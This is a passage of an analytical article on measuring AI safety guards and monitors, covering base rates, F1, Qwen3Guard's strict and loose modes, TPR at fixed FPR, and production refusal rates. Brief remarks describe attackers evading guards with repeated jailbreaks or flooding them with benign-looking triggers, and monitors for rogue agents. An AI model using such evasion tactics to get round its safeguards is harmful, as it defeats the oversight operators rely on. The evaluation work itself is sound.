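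Moving the cutoff changes which items count as harmful as well as how many, so it changes more than the base rate. But the change in base rate alone would have reversed the order of the top and bottom guards. With their TPRs and FPRs held at the values for the lowest cutoff, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian have equal F1 at a base rate of about 30%.

Harsh and colleagues also used recall to test whether larger guards are better, and found almost no correlation between size and recall. This test can't settle the question, because a large guard with a strict default threshold has low recall even if it ranks the items well. They suggest this explanation too, speculating that larger models may have more conservative thresholds.

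### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe (strict mode). Counting them as safe (loose mode) would have lowered its recall from 84% to 47% and moved it to tenth place. It would also have lowered its FPR from 46% to 7% and raised its balanced accuracy slightly, to 0.70.

Loose mode also makes it fairer to compare Qwen3Guard with the guards that flag few items. At an FPR of 7%, Qwen3Guard catches 47% of unsafe items and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. Qwen3Guard also beats ShieldGemma 2B and Llama Guard 4 on both recall and FPR. Its advantage over these three guards is therefore real on this dataset, though the recall ranking exaggerates it.

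The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores in strict and loose modes. On seven English prompt benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model scores higher in loose mode on ToxicChat (82.8% versus 68.9%) and OpenAI's moderation set (81.3% versus 68.8%), and higher in strict mode on the other five. The gap is widest on AegisSafetyTest, where the model scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode.

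The Qwen Team's published averages use the better mode for each benchmark. Keeping one mode throughout changes which guard comes first.

| Guard | Better mode per benchmark | Strict throughout | Loose throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.0% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

PolyGuard-Qwen 7B, a multilingual guard with only one setting, averages 87.0% on the same benchmarks, and WildGuard averages 85.8%. Both Qwen3Guard models score higher than these two when the mode can change between benchmarks. With a fixed mode, neither scores higher than PolyGuard-Qwen, and the smaller one also scores below WildGuard. The report's claim that the 0.6-billion-parameter model rivals guards more than ten times its size is still fair, but the model leads on these benchmarks only when it can switch modes.

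The Qwen Team's comparison, in the same report, of the 4-billion-parameter guard with and without the "controversial" label supports this reading. Without the label, the guard averages 85.8% on the prompt benchmarks. With it, the guard averages 89.4% if the mode can vary between benchmarks, but 85.6% in strict mode and 85.1% in loose mode. The extra label raised the average only because it gave the evaluators a choice of thresholds.

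The Qwen Team justifies switching modes between benchmarks by saying that the benchmarks follow different policies. AegisSafetyTest treats borderline prompts as unsafe, and OpenAI's moderation set is more permissive. An operator with a strict policy would reasonably choose strict mode. But operators have to choose before they see the labels, while the published averages use whichever mode scored higher on the test data. The rival models had only one setting, so their averages could not benefit from the same choice.

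Some of Qwen3Guard's leads hold in both strict and loose mode. On seven benchmarks of English replies, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6% in strict mode and 82.4% in loose mode, both above WildGuard's 79.9%. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, the same model averages 85.0% in strict mode, ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen's 80.9%, but only about 49% in loose mode, behind even the two ShieldGemma models.

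*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) avoids the problem by listing Qwen3Guard's loose and strict modes separately. In one of its multilingual comparisons, Qwen3Guard 4B averages 86.8 in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode, with ShieldGemma 9B between them at 86.0. Strict mode does better on RTP-LX, however, so knowing that traffic is multilingual is not enough for an operator to choose a mode.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticizes Qwen3Guard for offering only two modes and argues that its text output prevents operators from tuning a threshold. The first criticism is fair, but anyone who runs the open model can read the probabilities behind its verdict and set a threshold on them. Lek and colleagues used a score from Qwen3Guard to measure its calibration. Chu and colleagues likewise computed AUPRC from a Llama Guard model's token probabilities and reported it alongside F1 and FPR.

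### Averages of F1

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA to compare guards and moderation APIs. Its *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks them by average F1 over three prompt datasets. ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 450 prompts, 44% of them unsafe, and WildGuardTest has 1,699.

The average gives each dataset equal weight, but differences on ToxicChat may still determine the ranking, because F1 is very sensitive to false positives at a 7% base rate. In the Qwen Team's results, switching Qwen3Guard 8B from strict to loose mode raises F1 by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 3.3 on WildGuardTest. In a three-dataset average, those changes would add 4.6 points and subtract 1.1. Artificial Analysis included this model and converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", but does not explain in its published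 method how it counted "controversial" answers.

The prompts given to the guards could also affect the order. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their built-in instructions, while Artificial Analysis wrote policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. The ShieldGemma policy is broader than the one Padhi and colleagues used, but it still does not mention sexual content. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy explicitly allows romance scenes between consenting adults. On ToxicChat, a guard may be marked wrong for following these policies.

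NVIDIA also makes several of the guards in the ranking. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes its prompts. It plots recall against specificity (1 − FPR) for each dataset, so a reader can see whether a high F1 comes from catching more harmful text or from raising fewer false alarms. Those plots are more useful to an operator than the headline average.

### Other metrics for newer guards

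OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares models by multi-policy accuracy, which credits a model for an item only if its verdicts match the correct labels for every policy it was given. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scores 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. A model can score this low even if most of its individual verdicts are right. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

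The operating point still affects this metric. If few policies apply to a typical item, most correct labels are "no violation", which favors a model that rarely flags. That could partly explain why gpt-oss-safeguard beats gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's test but comes second to last in a ranking by recall. The two tests also use different policies and data, so the threshold may not be the main reason.

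Comparing detectors at a fixed FPR makes the results less dependent on default settings. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text, reports AUROC, AUPRC, and TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, so readers can check whether the same detector leads at each FPR. However, its main threshold is chosen to maximize macro-F1, which can favor a different detector when the base rate changes.

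*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, uses a single threshold for every dataset, chosen to give the highest F1 with an FPR of at most 1% on data held out from training. This rules out the switching between benchmarks that raised Qwen3Guard's averages. The evaluation also reports how much the threshold needed for the same FPR varies across data sources. If it varies a lot, the detector's FPR on some sources is much higher than the overall 1%.

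## How to report results for a stated base rate

Because an evaluator cannot know every reader's base rate, it helps to publish a guard's TPR and FPR at a given threshold. Readers can then calculate the guard's precision at their own base rate, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

### The procedure

1. Measure the TPR on harmful items and the FPR on harmless items that resemble the target traffic. The two samples need not be the same size. The best harmless sample is a random draw from the operator's own logs, after reviewers have removed the harmful messages.
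2. State the threshold and the data used to set it, which should not include the test items.
3. Calculate precision at several base rates.
4. Give a confidence interval for each result.

Suppose an evaluator sets a threshold using last month's logs and then tests the guard on 500 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless messages from this month. The guard flags 400 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless messages, so its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 0.5%. The table shows the expected results for a million messages.

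| Base rate | Harmful messages | Caught | False alarms | All flags | Precision | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 | 14% | 10% to 19% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 12,950 | 62% | 52% to 71% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 4,500 | 84,500 | 95% | 92% to 96% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 2,500 | 402,500 | 99.4% | 99.1% to 99.6% |

The intervals come from the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, which is 160 here. The standard error of its natural logarithm is

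√(1/400 − 1/500 + 1/25 − 1/5,000) = 0.20

which gives a 95% interval of 108 to 237 for the ratio. Multiplying each end by the base-rate odds gives the odds that a flag is right. Nearly all of the sum under the square root comes from 1/25, the term for the 25 false alarms. Testing four times as many harmful prompts would barely narrow the interval, while testing four times as many harmless messages would roughly halve the standard error.

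*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar table for defences against deception. It recommends separate figures for situations with different base rates, such as different kinds of request, and notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the items checked.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests the conversion on real data with one detector and three pools named after US economic announcements. Precision averaged 0.955 on the two pools with high base rates (100% and 82%). On the third, where the base rate was 10.5%, the formula predicted 0.177 and the measured precision was 0.183. The prediction used the third pool's own TPR and base rate, so the close match mainly confirms that the FPR carried over to that pool. An operator who has no labels from the target traffic should expect larger errors.

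### What zero false alarms can prove

If a guard's true FPR is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Harmless items, none flagged | Upper limit on FPR | Precision at that limit (base rate 0.1%, TPR 80%) |
|---|---|---|
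| 300 | 1% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 89% |

Zero false positives on 300 safe items is therefore not enough to support a claim that the FPR is 0.1%. Even a guard with a true FPR of 0.5% would produce no false positives on 300 safe items 22% of the time. The safe half of XSTest has only 250 prompts, so the lowest upper limit on the FPR it can support is 1.2%.

When Shire and Kim compared FPRs before and after model updates, they replaced any rate below 1/*n* with 1/*n*. This avoids dividing by zero, but it is not a cautious estimate. A guard with a true FPR of 1/*n* has about a 37% chance of producing no false alarms on *n* benign examples.

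### Precision at an assumed base rate

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether a monitor can predict from the first, innocent-looking steps of a plan that it will end in an unethical act. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical plans, but it reports precision at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of only 44%.

The 8% base rate comes from studies of harmful messages in ToxicChat and WildChat. *PreAct-Bench* describes this as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Because the paper also gives each monitor's miss rate, readers can work out the FPR and try other base rates.

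A monitor counts as informative in *PreAct-Bench* if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven monitors in the main comparison meets both conditions. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed 8% base rate. Only Gemma3-27B misses few enough unethical plans, and it would need a base rate of about 27% to reach 70% precision.

GPT-5.4's precision of 1.000 is less certain. The published rates imply that the benchmark has about 200 ethical plans in each of five domains. GPT-5.4 flagged none of them, but its FPR could still be as high as 0.3%. With its TPR of 69%, that FPR would give a precision of 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only 19% at 0.1%. A single error can noticeably lower measured precision. GPT-5-mini's precision of 0.930 in the academic domain corresponds to one false alarm in 200 ethical plans.

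*StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for rogue AI agents, uses its test set's base rate of 8.1% and calls it realistic. Its best monitor, a prompted language model, has a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts are correct. At a base rate of 1%, only 15% would be correct. Reporting this percentage for a range of base rates would have shown readers how much it depends on the assumed 8.1%.

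### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

An evaluator can also fix the FPR and report the TPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* includes one test set with 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording. The table compares a simple model based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) with DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. The results are averages over three training runs.

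| Detector | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.81 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.73 | 35% | 60% | 64% |

TF-IDF has the higher macro-F1, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at an FPR of 1%. A reader can calculate from these figures that, at a base rate of 1%, DeBERTa's precision would be about 26% at the strictest setting and 6% at the loosest.

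A figure such as "TPR at 5% FPR" is incomplete without the name of the harmless dataset, because the TPR also depends on that data. LLM Guard, an existing tool, caught 33% of attacks at a 5% FPR on a standard set of injection prompts, but only 0.3% at the same FPR on the set with attack-like harmless prompts.

These results still don't predict live performance, because the study takes each low-FPR threshold from the test set's own curve, and a threshold set on other data often gives a different FPR.

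The samples are also small. An FPR of 1% on 339 prompts means about three false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.6%. Another of the study's test sets has only 40 harmless prompts, so no threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 2.5%. DeBERTa's TPR at a 5% FPR also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three training runs, so its lead over TF-IDF at that setting could easily be due to chance.

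### Refusals on production traffic

Companies with live traffic can measure flags directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained to stop Anthropic's chatbot Claude from giving information about chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page says the increase was not statistically significant. But if a 95% interval centred on 0.38 includes zero, it also extends to at least 0.76, so the sample does not show that the increase was negligible.

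*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) used a much larger sample to test a newer system. The system ran for a month in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier labels real traffic but its labels trigger no action. It flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This flag rate includes correct flags, so it is not an FPR, but when harm is rare, the FPR cannot be much higher than the flag rate. The new system therefore produced at most about 500 false alarms per million queries, and Anthropic did not have to label any queries to establish this.

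An operator cannot work out precision from the flag rate alone. If a system flags 500 queries in a million and catches every real weapons request, 2% of its flags are right when there are 10 such requests and 80% are right when there are 400. The operator can estimate precision by having people label a random sample of the flagged queries. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a TPR on attacks in real traffic. They measured robustness by red-teaming, which found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

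The paper compares its 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the earlier figure is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, while the new one is the share of queries flagged. The paper also lists a production refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older design, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes in thresholds, training or measurement rather than from the new design.

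Thresholds also transferred imperfectly for two earlier systems in the same paper. Cunningham and colleagues set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. In this case, refusal rates were higher on the public log than in production, by a different amount for each system.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

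The flagged-share method from the section on thresholds estimates the base rate by subtracting the FPR from the flagged share and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced this correction for medical tests.

If the invented guard flags 1.295% of messages, the estimated base rate is (1.295 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 1.0%. Replacing the 0.5% with the ends of the 95% interval for the guard's FPR, 0.34% and 0.74%, gives base rates of 1.2% and 0.7%.

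If the guard flags only 0.4% of messages the next month, the formula gives a base rate of −0.13%, which is impossible. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal health surveys, a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Here, the FPR on the new traffic must be below the assumed 0.5%, because the guard cannot wrongly flag more messages than it flags in total.

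Replacing the negative estimate with zero would hide the problem. If every flag were correct, the base rate would be 0.4% / 0.8, or 0.5%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%, and the operator needs a new sample of labelled harmless messages to narrow that range.

The correction is also useless when a classifier flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The formula gives zero or less when the flagged share is zero, whatever the true defect rate. The 3/*n* rule also applies to missed items. Here *n* is 23, so the rule puts the check's TPR on such defects at no more than 13%.

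The check failed because its developers based the final verdict only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A language model noted possible bugs in more than half of a larger set of conversations, but the system discarded this information, and no statistical correction could have recovered it.

Even when a weak classifier does flag items, the estimated defect rate depends heavily on the FPR. If a check with a TPR of 20% flags 10% of conversations, the estimate is 50% if the FPR is 0% and 33% if it is 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimate magnifies errors in the assumed rates in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR). It also warns against using one set of error rates to compare several chatbots.

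### Adding the costs of misses and false alarms

Precision does not show whether a guard is worth running. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in 2006 to answer this question for medical prediction models. For a guard, it is

net benefit = π·TPR − *w* × (1 − π)·FPR

where *w* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The result is the share of messages that the guard correctly catches, minus a penalty for false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero.

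The next table gives the invented guard's net benefit per million messages, rounded to three significant figures. A value of 550 means the guard is worth as much as one that catches 550 harmful messages and raises no false alarms.

| Base rate | Guard, miss 20 times as bad | Guard, miss equally bad | Flag everything, miss 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 550 | −4,200 | −49,000 |
| 1% | 7,750 | 3,050 | −39,500 |
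| 10% | 79,800 | 75,500 | 55,000 |
| 50% | 400,000 | 398,000 | 475,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the guard raises about 6.2 false alarms for each harmful message it catches, so it is worth running only if a miss is more than 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 50%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every message is better than using the guard at this threshold.

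People disagree about how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss, so Vickers and Elkin recommended plotting net benefit over a range of ratios between the two harms, which they called a decision curve. The harm of a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests that requiring a confirmation call before a large bank transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

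Net benefit treats all misses as equally bad, so an operator who wants to stop both insults and instructions for making weapons should calculate it separately for each.

### When the base rate is unknown or changes

Operators often do not know their base rate, and published estimates may use the wrong unit. Kim and colleagues, who tested tools for checking scientific references, cite a finding that 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) at a machine learning conference had fabricated references. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the rate per reference should be much lower, possibly far below the 2% used in their main examples.

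This uncertainty is a reason to report a range of base rates rather than none. It also affects the number of false alarms less than it affects precision. In the first table, the guard raises about 5,000 false alarms per million messages whether the base rate is 0.1% or 1%. An operator who knows only that harm is rare can use that figure to decide how many reviewers to hire.

Attackers can change the base rate deliberately. If someone adds 9,000 varied attacks to a million messages with a base rate of 0.1%, and the guard catches 80% of the attacks, its precision rises from 14% to about 62% even though the guard has not improved. If the 9,000 messages are all copies of one jailbreak that the guard misses, precision stays at 14% and the TPR across all traffic drops to 8%.

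A table of base rates covers the first case but not the second, in which the harmful items have changed. Reporting the TPR for each type of attack helps with the second case. Red-teaming, which Cunningham and colleagues used, also helps because red-teamers can look for attacks that the test set lacks. Attackers can also raise the FPR by sending harmless messages written to set off the guard and overwhelm its reviewers.

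### Harmless items that do not resemble the traffic

Reweighting a dataset changes how much its harmless items count, but it does not make them more like real traffic.

The dataset that Chu and colleagues built for TWGuard, a guard for Taiwanese users, has a realistic base rate of 7.18%, close to ToxicChat's. A language model wrote 633 of its 1,302 harmful prompts by turning safe prompts into unsafe ones. The harmless prompts come from those that automatic filters had scored as low in toxicity, so an FPR measured on them is probably lower than it would be on real traffic, which also includes harmless messages that look suspicious.

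A small share of harmless messages that look suspicious can account for most false positives. Suppose a guard flags 0.2% of ordinary harmless messages and 10% of suspicious-looking ones. If a tenth of harmless traffic looks suspicious, the overall FPR is about 1.2%, six times the rate on ordinary messages. If the test set leaves out the suspicious-looking messages, the measured FPR will be too low, and changing the base rate won't correct it.

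### Using one number for a leaderboard

Someone choosing among dozens of guards needs a way to shorten the list, and a leaderboard with one score per guard is easier to read than a table of base rates. The leaderboard could rank guards by TPR at a 1% FPR on a named sample of real traffic, with thresholds set on separate data. The ranking would then not depend on the test set's base rate.

A single ranking would still favor some operators over others. In the prompt-injection test, DeBERTa catches more attacks at a 1% FPR and TF-IDF catches more at 10%, so an operator who can tolerate many false alarms might reject the detector that is better for them. Publishing each guard's TPR at several FPRs beside its rank would let operators sort the list by TPR at the FPR they can accept.
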